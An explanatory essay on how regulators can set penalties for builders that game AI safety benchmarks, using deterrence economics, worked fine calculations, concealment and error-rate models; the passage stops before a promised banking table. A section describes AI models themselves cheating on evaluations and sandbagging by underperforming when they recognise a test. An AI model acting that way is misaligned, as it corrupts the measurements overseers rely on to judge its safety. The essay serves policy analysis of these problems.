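# Penalties for gaming AI safety benchmarks: how regulators can set them and how builders respond

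## What gaming a safety benchmark means, and what penalties are available

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule used to judge whether an AI system is safe enough. For a chatbot, the tasks are mostly hazardous requests, such as asking how to make a nerve agent, and the score is the share of replies that contain nothing harmful. Once a regulator makes permission to sell a system depend on its score, the company that builds it (the builder) can get permission either by making the system safer or by raising the score without making the system safer.

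Suppose the required score is 900 clean replies out of 1,000, and a builder's chatbot gives 860. The builder can work out why the model gives harmful answers, retrain it and check that it is still useful, which may take months. Or the builder can get hold of the test questions, pick 40 of the 140 that the model fails, and train it to refuse those 40. The chatbot would then pass the test, but it would still fail about 140 of 1,000 new questions of the same kind.

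The 90 percent figure comes from a real Chinese standard that took effect in November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. It also instructs providers to refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content. This rules out the easiest way to reach 90 percent, which is to refuse every question.

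The regulator decides what counts as safe. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese officials were testing companies' models with questions about political topics and President Xi Jinping. A builder can game a test of political conformity as easily as a test of chemistry, whether or not political conformity should count as safety.

### From honest preparation to cheating

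Gaming means raising a test result by means that do not improve the property the test exists to measure. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for governing high-risk AI, links the problem to Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. The definition is simple enough, but builders get from ordinary preparation to fraud by small steps:

1. Practising the test's format. The builder checks that the model can read the questions and reply in the layout the scoring software expects. Nobody objects to this, since a failure over layout has nothing to do with safety.
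2. Training on similar tasks. The builder collects hazardous requests like those in the test and trains the model to handle them. If the model gets better at hazardous requests in general, the higher score is honest. If it has only picked up the test's habits of phrasing, the score overstates the gain.
3. Training on the test items. The model learns the answers to the very questions that will decide its score, like the 40 above.
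4. Submitting a version that will not be sold. The evaluator (whoever runs the test) receives a specially cautious model, and customers get a looser one.
5. Making the system behave differently under test. The product carries a part or program, known as a defeat device, that recognises the test and switches to good behaviour, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.
6. Hiding a dangerous ability by scoring low on purpose, or sandbagging. Here the favourable result is a bad one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to risk thresholds that tests inform, as O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*, so a model that looks incompetent at biology may escape restrictions that a competent one would face.

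Most people would call it cheating to deliberately train on the test items, submit an undisclosed special version, build in a defeat device, or sandbag. People disagree about cases close to these.

Training on similar tasks is the broadest of these practices. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate and invites builders to practise for it. *Technical Users* describes 12,000 practice prompts for each language and another 12,000 secret prompts for the official test. Builders may keep practising until the model is ready, and one of the practice tests uses the same private scoring model as the official test. This could be seen as coaching, but MLCommons withholds the official prompts to stop builders gaming the benchmark by training on them. The arrangement seems sensible, though it can only catch memorised questions. A model that has learned the general style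 of the prompts will do well on both sets, because both come from the same pool.

Training on a benchmark's questions is a harder case than it looks, because it can happen by accident. Many benchmarks publish their questions, and builders train models on enormous quantities of text from the internet. MLCommons (2026) notes that many builders have policies against training on test data but still have difficulty keeping it out. The resulting score is as false as one inflated on purpose.

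A builder may also submit exactly what it sells and then update the product two weeks later. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such changes can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. A builder that makes only a weak effort to draw out its model's dangerous abilities gets the same low score as one that sandbags by suppressing them, and can truthfully say that it hid nothing.

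### Why the line has to come first

A regulator who wants to punish gaming has to say in advance which of these acts count. Existing rules conflict, so a builder could follow one and break another. The Chinese standard suggests that providers keep a bank of test questions known to provoke risky output, use it "to optimize the model", and then test again. The clause does not require them to keep training questions separate from the questions they are scored on. An early version of the rules for MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, forbids entrants from encoding any information about the content of the test data, in any form.

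If the definition of gaming is vague, a cautious builder will avoid anything that might count as gaming. It may even stop training on hazardous requests, although the regulator wants that safety work done. A bold builder will carry on and argue later that its training was allowed. The regulator is also more likely to penalize a builder that did not game the benchmark.

The definition of gaming also determines what the regulator must prove. A ban on *intentionally* training on test items spares builders who did so by accident, but it requires evidence of what people inside the company knew, which is hard to get. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out material deception by the company.

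Some operators therefore base their rules on things anyone can check. Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, a company may not publish a practice score, and when it states an official grade it must give the system, the language, the benchmark version and the date it looked up the result. An outsider can verify compliance by reading the advertisement. But a builder can follow all of these rules and still have trained on leaked questions.

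A builder can also leave the model and the test alone and work on the report. This matters most where the law requires repeated reporting after a product is on sale, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, point out that earlier research on AI auditing mostly assumed an honest firm on the other side of the table. They simulate five dishonest ones:

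- a firm that reports old figures, so that bad news arrives late;
- a firm that adds a fixed amount to every figure;
- a firm that computes the figure several ways and reports the best;
- a firm that shrinks its sample when results are poor, and nudges the figure up as well;
- a firm that reports honestly in the rounds it knows the auditor will check, and inflates the rest.

Some of this gaming takes little dishonesty. In the simulation, the firm that shops among definitions draws five estimates, each scattered around the truth with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. It reports the highest, which is on average about 4.7 points above the truth. That would raise the 86 percent chatbot to nearly 91 percent, though each of the five estimates might be defensible on its own.

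A firm can get a false report past the auditor by shrinking the sample, because the auditor allows for more chance error in smaller samples. The simulated auditor objects when the gap between the reported rate *p* and the true rate exceeds a tolerance plus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the sample size. Suppose the tolerance is zero and a firm reports 90 percent when the true rate is 85. With 1,000 cases, the allowance is 1.9 points and the auditor objects. With 100 cases, it is 5.9 points and the auditor accepts the same report. A minimum sample size prevents this, and random audits on a schedule the auditor keeps private expose a firm that is honest only on inspection days. These results come from a simulation whose parameters Burnat and Davidson did not fit to any real company, so they don't show how common the tactics are.

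### When the model does the cheating

In the cases so far, people are behind the gaming, but AI models now also cheat on tests without being told to. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines this as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that spoils the measurement. For example, a model might look up the answers online or satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task.

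*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation gaming" for something the model does, and O'Brien uses "sandbagging" for a model that recognises a test and underperforms. To avoid confusion, "gaming" on its own refers below to something the builder does.

The distinction matters because a penalty can only fall on somebody who could have chosen otherwise. Fining a builder for a trick its model used makes sense if the builder could have found the trick by reading the test records. A builder that finds the trick and submits the score anyway is no longer just unlucky, but is gaming the benchmark. The score is wrong in either case, so the distinction makes no difference to the people who use it.

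### Pass marks and rankings

Which builders are tempted to game a benchmark, and how strongly, depends on how scores are rewarded. When only reaching a pass mark matters, the temptation is strongest just below it. If the mark is 900 clean replies, a builder at 860 needs 40 more and has a strong incentive to game. A builder at 950 gains nothing by gaming, and one at 500 would have to game on a scale that is hard to hide.

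In a ranking regime, the reward depends on a builder's score or its place relative to others. Extra points can help a builder at any level, so the best may have as much reason to cheat as the worst. One builder's gaming also pushes an honest rival down the table, whereas under a pass mark the rival at least keeps its approval. Many real schemes fall between the two. AILuminate, for example, publishes grades such as "Very Good", which work as a small set of pass marks.

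*AI Deployment Authorisation* recommends requiring systems to meet several pass marks at once, so that high accuracy cannot make up for weak human control. This stops builders from collecting easy points in one area to offset failures in another, but it leaves them several marks to game instead of one. The proposal also requires checkable evidence for every score, which probably does more to prevent gaming.

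### What a penalty is for, and the forms it can take

A penalty can serve four purposes. Deterrence is the obvious one: a builder weighing up whether to game decides against it. Removal of gain takes back what the false score earned, and compensation goes to those who lost by it, such as injured users or honest rivals. The remaining purpose is to keep the score informative. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) states the aim for companies that build products on other firms' models: "A better score should mean a safer model." Benchmarks struggle to stay that way. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, an independent framework that rated 26 AI benchmarks on how well they hold their value over time, and the median was 5 out of 100. (AILuminate got 75, which MLCommons has an interest in reporting.)

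No single penalty does all four jobs. A fine paid to the treasury may deter, but it compensates nobody and can leave the false score on display. Striking out the score corrects the record, yet the builder at 860 had no pass to begin with, so if that is all that happens, its attempt at gaming cost it next to nothing. The main forms are these:

- Fixed fine. A set sum per offence, easy to announce. The same sum can ruin a start-up and vanish in a large company's accounts.
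- Fine per unit sold. It grows with the number of products that went out on a false score. Cars are easy to count; for a chatbot the regulator would have to choose between users, subscriptions and queries.
- Share of turnover. This scales with the size of the company, whatever the size of the offence. The EU's AI Act sets its maximum fines partly this way.
- Repayment of gains. The builder hands over what the false score earned, and somebody has to estimate what it would have earned honestly.
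- Voided score. The evaluator strikes out the result. Under MLPerf's submission rules the entrants themselves can exclude a submission they judge deceptive, by a two-thirds vote, which makes competitors the jury.
- Withdrawn approval. The product leaves the market, and customers who rely on it lose it too.
- Debarment. The company or a named person may not apply for approval for a period, or ever again. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for auditors: a supervisory body with power to revoke their accreditation.
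- Personal liability. Managers or engineers pay fines, lose their posts or go to prison, where otherwise shareholders would bear the cost of a decision they never saw.
- Publicity. The regulator names the builder and describes what it did. This is cheap and quick, and it hurts only if customers care.

Regulators rarely have all of these penalties available. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of the market for AI models, gives its regulator seven choices each month, including doing nothing, a public advisory, a compulsory audit, a financial penalty and an emergency investigation. The choices do not include withdrawing approval or debarment. In the version that runs on fixed rules, the regulator must wait ten months between financial penalties and four months between advisories. A regulator with only these powers could fine the builder of the 86 percent chatbot but could not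 take the chatbot off the market.

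## How large a penalty must be before honest safety work pays

A regulator that can fine a builder, but cannot take its product off the market, needs to know how large the fine has to be. The usual answer comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. The assumption probably fits a company with a finance department better than an individual offender.

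Let *Y* be what the offender gets out of the offence, *f* the punishment expressed in money, and *p* the probability of conviction. With probability *p* the offender ends up with *Y* − *f*, and otherwise keeps *Y*. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome (economists call this risk neutral), the offence is worth

*p*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*Y* = *Y* − *pf*

*pf* is the expected penalty. An offender is better off committing the offence as long as *Y* − *pf* is more than they could get by obeying the rules.

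### A worked example

Suppose passing a safety benchmark is worth $100 million to a builder. Honest safety work that would get the system through costs $40 million, and gaming the test costs $5 million. There is a one in ten chance that the regulator discovers the gaming, proves it and punishes it. With all sums in millions and a fine of *F*, the builder compares:

- honest work: 100 − 40 = 60
- gaming: 100 − 5 − 0.1*F* = 95 − 0.1*F*

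Honesty pays once the expected penalty, 0.1*F*, reaches 35. The fine must therefore be 350, or a shade more to break the tie.

The 35 is what the builder saves by gaming, 40 minus 5. The value of passing doesn't affect this figure, because the builder collects the 100 either way. The regulator can therefore set the penalty without knowing how much the market is worth, but it does need to know what honest safety work would have cost, and the builder knows that far better.

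The required fine depends heavily on detection. It also falls if the regulator can withdraw approval from a builder it catches. Suppose that happens partway through the product's life and costs the builder 60 in lost business. The builder then stands to lose *F* + 60 rather than *F*:

| Detection probability | Fine needed | Fine needed if a caught builder also loses 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 700 | 640 |
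| 0.1 | 350 | 290 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 10 |
| 1 | 35 | none |

A fine below 35 leaves gaming cheaper than honest safety work, even if the regulator catches every offender. With a fine of 30, for example, gaming costs a builder who is caught 35 in total, while honest work costs 40. A regulator whose maximum fine is below 35 therefore can't make up for it with better investigators.

A builder decides based on how likely it thinks it is to be caught, so a regulator that doubles its audit staff deters nobody until builders notice. Builders can also spend money on concealment to lower their chance of being caught, which the table does not account for.

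### Large fines or frequent audits

A fine of 350 with a one-in-ten chance of being caught and a fine of 70 with a one-in-two chance both give an expected penalty of 35, but the larger fine costs the regulator less to enforce. Suppose the regulator oversees 20 builders, each audit costs 2, and an audit always exposes gaming. Auditing half the builders costs 20, while auditing a tenth of them costs 4. Becker concluded more generally that if offenders are risk neutral, society saves money by cutting the probability of conviction and raising the punishment to match, almost without limit.

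People with judicial experience commonly hold that certainty of conviction deters more than severity does, but Becker showed that in his framework this can be true only of offenders who like risk. Estimates from US state data on seven felonies, including robbery and burglary, also suggested that certainty deters more. It's hard to say whether the boards of AI companies like risk too. If they are cautious, a rare fine of 350 deters them more than a frequent fine of 70. Becker also raised the possibility that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict, which would lower the detection probability when the regulator is relying on a large fine. A regulator also can't collect a fine of 350 in full from a builder that has only 50.

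The single threshold of 35 also assumes that all builders face the same costs, which they won't in practice. Suppose honest safety work costs between 20 and 60, spread evenly across builders, while gaming still costs each of them 5. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a fine of 350 makes only half of them honest. Reaching the builder with the highest safety costs takes a fine of 550. A regulator that sets its fine by the average builder should expect those with the most safety work left to do to keep gaming, and those are probably the builders it worries about most.

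### Should the fine follow the harm or the gain?

The fine of 350 is based on the builder's gain, whereas the standard rule in law and economics is based on the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in their survey *law, public enforcement of*, give the best fine for a risk-neutral offender as *h*/*p*, the harm divided by the probability of detection. They trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. With this fine, the expected penalty equals the harm (*p* × *h*/*p* = *h*), so a risk-neutral offender breaks the rule only when the gain exceeds the harm.

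For a gamed benchmark, *h* has to be an expected harm, since most gamed systems will not cause a disaster. Suppose a chatbot approved on a gamed benchmark has a 1 in 50 chance of contributing to an accident costing 10,000. The expected harm is 200, and if the chance of catching the builder is one in ten, the fine is 2,000. The regulator could instead wait for the accident and fine the builder then, but the fine would have to be at least 10,000. Polinsky and Shavell point out that punishing the dangerous act requires smaller sanctions than punishing the damage, which helps when offenders have limited assets. They would also add the public cost of imposing the fine, so a cost of 10 would raise the fine to 2,010.

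Fines of 350 and 2,000 would both deter the builder in the example, but the two ways of setting the fine lead to different results when the harm is small. If the expected harm were only 20, the harm rule would give a fine of 200 and an expected penalty of 20, and the builder would game the benchmark. Under the harm rule, that is the right outcome, because spending an extra 35 on safety would prevent only 20 of harm.

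That reasoning seems out of place here, though it makes sense for a factory whose output is worth more than the harm its smoke does. By setting the pass mark, the regulator has already decided that the safety work is worth doing. If it changes its mind, it can openly lower the mark for everyone rather than let some builders pay to get around it. The harm also includes damage to everyone else who relies on the scores, which is hard to quantify.

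A better argument for basing penalties on harm is that courts make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, consider an act that gains the offender $1,000. If a court estimates the gain at $950 and charges that amount, the offender keeps $50 and goes ahead, whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. A court that charges for the harm can greatly underestimate a $200,000 loss and still deter the act.

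The builder's case works the same way. Suppose the regulator thinks honest safety work costs 38 when it really costs 40. It estimates that gaming saves the builder 33 and sets the fine at 330, so the builder games and comes out 2 ahead. An error about detection can have the same effect. If the true probability of detection is 0.08, a fine of 350 carries an expected penalty of only 28, which is less than the 35 the builder saves. If the regulator instead bases the fine on harm and underestimates the harm by half, at 100 instead of 200, the fine is 1,000. The expected penalty is then 100, far more than the builder would save by gaming, so the builder stays honest.

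To see how much this matters, Polinsky and Shavell imagined a million people whose gains and harms ranged independently from $1 to $100. Courts punished only acts that appeared to do more harm than good, and people knew in advance what mistake the court would make. With errors of up to $1 in measuring both gain and harm, gain-based liability cut total welfare by 32 percent from its ideal level, and harm-based liability cut it by less than 1 percent. When errors about harm could reach $25, the loss was 35 percent under gain-based liability and 4 percent under harm-based liability.

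The result depends on charging the offender exactly the estimated gain, but a regulator can add a margin. The US racketeering statute that Polinsky and Shavell cite allows fines of up to twice the gross profits. If the regulator in the example doubled its estimate of the saving before dividing by the detection probability, it could underestimate the saving by almost half and still set a fine large enough to deter. An honest builder pays nothing extra for that margin, provided the regulator never accuses it falsely. For safety benchmarks, a gain-based fine with a generous multiplier looks more workable than *h*/*p*, because costs are at least recorded somewhere in the company, while estimates of harm are mostly guesswork.

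The harm rule is still useful for checking whether a large fine is out of proportion. Trellis' *Is this Volkswagen's Deepwater Horizon?*, an economist's commentary, put the damage from the extra nitrogen oxides of a cheating Volkswagen diesel at about $232 per car over three years. The US Environmental Protection Agency could ask for up to $37,500 per car, roughly 160 times as much. But if Volkswagen's executives thought they had a 1 percent chance of getting caught, dividing the harm by that chance gives a fine of $23,200 per car. At 0.6 percent, the fine would exceed the $37,500 maximum. The $232 is a rough estimate for a single pollutant, so the total damage would be higher.

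### Builders that would rather leave

Besides doing honest work or gaming the benchmark, the builder can decline to submit anything, which earns it zero. A builder to whom passing is worth 100 would never choose this, since honest work earns it 60. But a smaller builder may face the same costs when passing is worth only 30 to it. That builder would lose 10 by doing honest work, while gaming would earn it 25 minus the expected penalty.

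| Fine (detection 0.1) | Larger builder: gaming / honest | Larger builder's choice | Smaller builder: gaming / honest | Smaller builder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 / 60 | games | 25 / −10 | games |
| 200 | 75 / 60 | games | 5 / −10 | games |
| 300 | 65 / 60 | games | −5 / −10 | withdraws |
| 400 | 55 / 60 | honest | −15 / −10 | withdraws |

At a fine of 300, the smaller builder leaves the market and the larger one still games the benchmark, so competition falls and nobody does any more safety work. Offences fall by half, so anyone counting only those might wrongly conclude that the fine was working.

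The smaller builder's exit does little harm to safety, because at these costs it would never have done the honest work. A regulator that wants small companies to stay in the market and do honest work can't achieve this by adjusting the fine. Scaling the fine to the size of the business, as turnover-based fines do, makes the problem worse in this example. If the fine is 3.5 times the value of passing, the larger builder faces a fine of 350, which is just enough to deter it from gaming the benchmark. The smaller builder faces a fine of 105, an expected penalty of only 10.5, so it stays in the market and games the benchmark.

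Cheaper safety work does help. If the regulator shared tools or paid part of the cost, so that honest work cost each builder 25 instead of 40, the saving from gaming would drop to 20. A fine of 200 would then be enough for both builders, and the smaller one would make a profit of 5 by being honest. The regulator or the taxpayer would have to pay the other 15 per builder, but that may be cheaper than raising the detection probability.

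### When a builder does some of each

Few builders are wholly honest or wholly dishonest. A more realistic builder does some safety work and covers the remaining gap by gaming. To see what a penalty does to that mixture, suppose the pass mark is 10 points and each unit of either kind of effort raises the score by one point. The builder chooses *s* units of safety effort and *g* units of gaming, with *s* + *g* = 10. (The costs below are in arbitrary units, unconnected to the millions above.)

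Safety effort costs 4*s*²/2 and gaming costs *g*²/2. The squares mean that each further unit costs more than the one before, as the easy fixes and the easy tricks run out. The 4 makes safety effort four times as expensive as the same amount of gaming. The regulator adds an expected penalty of *t* for each unit of gaming, so that the builder's total bill is

4*s*²/2 + *g*²/2 + *tg*

One more unit of safety effort costs about 4*s*, and one more unit of gaming costs about *g* + *t*. If one of these were lower than the other, the builder could save money by shifting effort towards it, so at the cheapest mixture they are equal: 4*s* = *g* + *t*. Putting in *g* = 10 − *s* gives 5*s* = 10 + *t*, and therefore

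*s* = (10 + *t*)/5 and *g* = (40 − *t*)/5

| Expected penalty per unit, *t* | Safety effort, *s* | Gaming, *g* | Expected penalty paid | Builder's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 80 | 160 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

With no penalty, four fifths of the score comes from gaming. Each increase of 5 in the expected penalty, *t*, moves one unit of effort from gaming to safety, until gaming stops at *t* = 40. Further increases have no effect. A regulator that detects gaming with probability 0.1 has to announce a fine of 400 per unit to bring *t* to 40.

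The builder can pass at a cost of 40 by gaming 8 units, or at a cost of 200 without gaming. A flat fine for any gaming therefore doesn't change what the builder does until the expected fine reaches 160, when it stops gaming altogether. A fine per unit produces some extra safety work from the start, but it requires the regulator to measure how much gaming took place, not just show that some did.

In this version too, the builder can give up. Its total cost rises from 40 to 200 as the penalty takes effect, so if passing is worth 150 to it, it gives up when the penalty *t* reaches about 17.6. By then its safety work has risen from 2 units to 5.5, but a further increase in the penalty reduces that to zero because the builder no longer makes the product.

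### Why the reward scheme decides the effect

Suppose instead that there is no pass mark and the builder earns 8 for every point it scores, roughly as in a ranking regime, with the same costs and penalty. The builder adds safety effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, 4*s* = 8, so *s* = 2. It adds gaming until *g* + *t* = 8, so *g* = 8 − *t*, or zero if *t* exceeds 8.

| *t* | Pass mark of 10: *s* / *g* | Reward of 8 per point: *s* / *g* |
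|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 8 | 2 / 8 |
| 4 | 2.8 / 7.2 | 2 / 4 |
| 8 | 3.6 / 6.4 | 2 / 0 |
| 20 | 6 / 4 | 2 / 0 |
| 40 | 10 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

The two builders start out identical but respond differently to a penalty. Under the reward per point, a small penalty eliminates gaming but adds no safety. Under the pass mark, gaming is harder to eliminate, but the builder replaces every unit of gaming that the penalty removes with safety work.

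Under a pass mark, a builder that gives up a unit of gaming falls one point short and fails unless it earns that point through honest safety work. The reward per point requires no particular score, so the builder accepts a lower one. The next unit of safety work is still worth 8 to it, so it has no reason to do more.

A penalty under the per-point scheme still lowers the published score from 10 to the 2 that the system deserves, so customers who read it are no longer misled. But a regulator that also wants a safer system has to raise the reward for honest points or lower the cost of earning them. Halving the cost of safety effort, from 4*s*²/2 to 2*s*²/2, would double *s* to 4.

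These results assume that the costs of gaming and safety work are separate, so that doing one doesn't make the other more expensive. In a small company, the same engineers may do both. Adding a term *sg* to the costs makes each activity more expensive as the builder does more of the other. In the per-point case, safety work *s* is then *t*/3 and gaming *g* is 8 − 4*t*/3, for penalties *t* up to 6. Without a penalty, the builder only games the benchmark. At *t* = 6 it has stopped gaming and does 2 units of safety work, because the penalty has freed its staff. Larger penalties don't increase safety work further. A penalty can therefore add some safety work without a pass mark if gaming was crowding it out.

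The per-point model also holds the value of a point fixed. In a real ranking, that value depends on what rivals do. If they all stop gaming the benchmark at once, a point earned through honest safety work may become worth more or less.

### Setting a fine without knowing the builder's costs

Every calculation above assumed that the builder's costs were known. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines how a regulator might act without knowing them. The paper simulates two regulators and a builder that wants an accurate model. The fairness regulator limits how far the model's predictions may differ between groups of people, and the privacy regulator limits how much the model may reveal about any individual in its training data.

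Each regulator charges a fine equal to a constant *C* times the amount by which the model exceeds the limit, and nothing if the model is within the limit. The builder minimises the model's error rate plus the fines, with each fine multiplied by a number λ that expresses how much the builder minds paying. Only the builder knows λ, and Yaghini and colleagues observe that a company has no reason to disclose how much a fine would influence it.

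They warn that if *C* is too low, the builder absorbs the fine as a "cost-of-doing-business" and carries on, and if it is too high, the builder may decide not to take part. In the earlier example, the larger builder did the first and the smaller builder did the second, but here a single builder could do either. The right *C* just offsets what the builder gains from exceeding the limit, which is the gain-based rule again.

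A regulator can find the necessary penalty by training its own models and measuring how much accuracy they lose as privacy or fairness improves. It can also start with a low fine and raise it until the violations stop. In one experiment, on models that classify faces by gender, the privacy and fairness regulators both began with a penalty constant of *C* = 1. Many of the simulated builders exceeded the fairness limit by 6 percent. When the regulators tripled both constants, the fairness violations disappeared but the privacy violations grew. Raising the privacy constant to 4.5 stopped the remaining privacy violations.

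In the simulation, very large privacy fines sometimes led to slightly weaker privacy than moderate ones, especially when fairness fines were small. A builder balancing several requirements can respond to a fine on one of them in ways that a regulator looking at that requirement alone would not predict. Yaghini and colleagues also caution that a fine suited to one task may be ineffective or too strict for another, even within image recognition.

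Their builders miss specifications but do not game the measurement. The regulators estimate each violation without allowing for tampering, and they always collect the fine, so the detection probability is in effect 1. If a regulator copied this scheme, a builder that could fake its fairness score would escape *C* for every unit of violation it hid, so a larger fine for missing the specification would make faking more attractive. The regulator would need a separate and heavier penalty for the faking itself. Raising fines in steps would also become unreliable, because when the measured violations fell, the regulator could not tell whether builders had improved their models or become better at passing the test.

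## When a heavier penalty makes gaming or safety worse

In the worked example, passing is worth $100 million, safety work costs $40 million, gaming costs $5 million, and the regulator detects gaming one time in ten. A fine of $350 million is just enough to make gaming no more profitable than honest safety work. But the example assumes that the builder can't hide what it did, that the regulator never fines an honest builder, that there is only one way to game, and that the builder can pay the fine. If any of these assumptions fails, the necessary fine changes, and sometimes a larger fine makes gaming or safety worse.

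### Builders that hide their gaming

A builder can spend money on concealment. It might delete training logs, or reword leaked test questions so that a search of its training data doesn't find them. Suppose that spending *a* on concealment lowers the detection probability to 0.1 × e^(−*a*/10). The first 10 spent brings it down from 10 percent to 3.7, and the next 10 to 1.4. With a fine of *F*, the builder chooses *a* to make this sum as small as possible:

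*a* + 0.1*F* × e^(−*a*/10)

The builder keeps buying concealment as long as another unit cuts expected fines by more than 1. Each further unit saves 0.01*F* × e^(−*a*/10), so the builder stops when this equals 1, which gives *a* = 10 × ln(*F*/100) for any fine above 100.

| Fine | Spent on concealment | Detection probability | Expected fine | Total cost of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10% | 10 | 15 |
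| 350 | 12.5 | 2.9% | 10 | 27.5 |
| 700 | 19.5 | 1.4% | 10 | 34.5 |
| 1,218 | 25 | 0.8% | 10 | 40 |

At a fine of 350, gaming costs the builder 27.5 in total and honest safety work costs 40, so the builder games. Raising the fine above 100 doesn't increase the expected fine, because the builder hides just enough to keep the expected fine at 10. A larger fine deters gaming only by making the builder spend more on hiding, and doubling the fine adds only about 7 to that spending. Honest work becomes cheaper than gaming only when the fine exceeds about 1,218.

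The regulator also catches fewer builders. Of every 100 builders that game, it would catch ten when the fine is 100 and three when the fine is 350, and it could easily mistake that drop for success. *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (2008) describes a worse possibility, in which a harsher policy leads to fewer arrests but more crime. That can't happen in the example, because a larger fine always makes gaming more expensive.

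Becker's argument for very large fines and few inspections does not account for concealment. Malik (1990) showed in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best when offenders can pay to avoid being caught. The 12.5 that the builder spends on hiding does not improve safety.

Tabbach (2010) replies that the law should sometimes encourage offenders to spend money on avoidance, because the spending itself punishes them and may replace punishments that cost society more, such as prison. This is partly right. At a fine of 1,218, the builder is deterred mainly by the 25 it would have to spend on hiding, and it never spends that money because it decides not to game. But a builder whose safety work costs 60 would still game at that fine and waste the 25. Deterring that builder takes a fine of about 9,000.

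### Detection that money can't buy off

More auditing of the same kind lowers the necessary fine only in proportion. If the detection probability started at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the fine would halve to 609. Checks that the builder can't influence help much more. For example, the regulator could buy access to the chatbot as an ordinary customer and test it on new questions.

Suppose such checks account for half of the original 10 percent chance of detection, so that the chance becomes 0.05 + 0.05 × e^(−*a*/10). The builder can still hide its records, but its chance of being caught never drops below 5 percent. The fine needed falls from 1,218 to about 375, although a builder that hides nothing is no more likely to be caught than before.

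The regulator can also punish concealment. Stanley (1995) argues that if concealment is easy to measure, the penalty should depend partly on its extent, so that hiding a crime well leaves the offender worse off overall than committing it openly. But a surcharge that is too small can increase concealment without stopping the gaming. Suppose the regulator fines a builder it catches 350, plus 25 for every 1 spent on hiding. The builder still games, and it raises its spending on hiding from 12.5 to about 16 because being caught is now much worse. Gaming becomes unprofitable only when the surcharge reaches about 38 for every 1 spent.

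Sanchirico (2006) argues in *Detection Avoidance* that sanctions are, in general, a rather weak way to discourage concealment. They give offenders a reason to hide less, but also to hide more carefully whatever they still do.

A charge on concealment works better if the regulator can collect it without proving that the builder gamed. The regulator could require builders to keep their training data and logs, and fine them for gaps. If each unit of hiding brings an expected charge of 2.5, the first unit costs the builder 3.5 in total and saves it 3.5 in expected fines. The builder no longer gains by hiding, and the original fine of 350 is enough again. Honest builders also lose files, so the regulator would have to allow for some accidents.

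Tax law suggests another approach for cases where nobody can measure how hard the offender tried to hide. *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* notes that a false deduction is harder to spot when it sits on the same line of a tax return as a large genuine one. It proposes an extra penalty equal to a fraction of the genuine amount, so the penalty grows the better the false deduction is hidden. A benchmark regulator might similarly scale its fine to the size of the training file in which a builder hid the leaked questions. However, AI companies have good reasons to use enormous training files, so the fraction would have to be tiny.

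### When the regulator fines honest builders

Test questions can leak into training data by accident, so an honest builder may look guilty. Suppose the regulator fines honest builders with probability 0.02. Honest work then earns 60 − 0.02*F* and gaming earns 95 − 0.1*F*. To make these equal, 0.08*F* must be 35, so the fine must be 437.5. More generally, the fine must be 35 divided by the difference between the two probabilities of being fined.

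| Chance of fining an honest builder | Fine needed | Expected fine for an honest builder | Passing must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 437.5 | 8.75 | 48.75 |
| 0.05 | 700 | 35 | 75 |
| 0.08 | 1,750 | 140 | 180 |

An honest builder for whom passing is worth 48 would make a profit of 8 if the regulator never made mistakes. With a 2 percent error rate and a fine of 437.5, the builder expects to lose 0.75 and leaves the market. At an error rate of 8 percent, even the builder for whom passing is worth 100 leaves. If the regulator is as likely to fine an honest builder as a dishonest one, no fine deters anybody.

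A stricter standard of proof can help, although it lets more guilty builders go unpunished. Suppose it halves the chance of catching a gaming builder to 0.05 but reduces the chance of wrongly fining an honest one from 0.02 to 0.002. The necessary fine rises to about 729, but an honest builder expects to pay only about 1.5, so the one who values passing at 48 can stay.

### A graduated penalty in banking

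Bank supervisors have to decide how to treat results that might be bad luck, and they have published their error rates. A bank can use its own model to calculate the capital it must hold against trading losses, which gives it a reason to prefer a model that understates risk. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, therefore requires a check called backtesting. Each day the model produces a loss figure that the bank's actual loss should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors count how many times the actual loss was larger over 250 trading days, and call each of those days an exception. A good model should have two or three exceptions.

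The number of exceptions determines a multiplier in the bank's capital requirement. The table combines the multipliers with the error rates in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The bad model in the last column covers 97 percent of days instead of 99.

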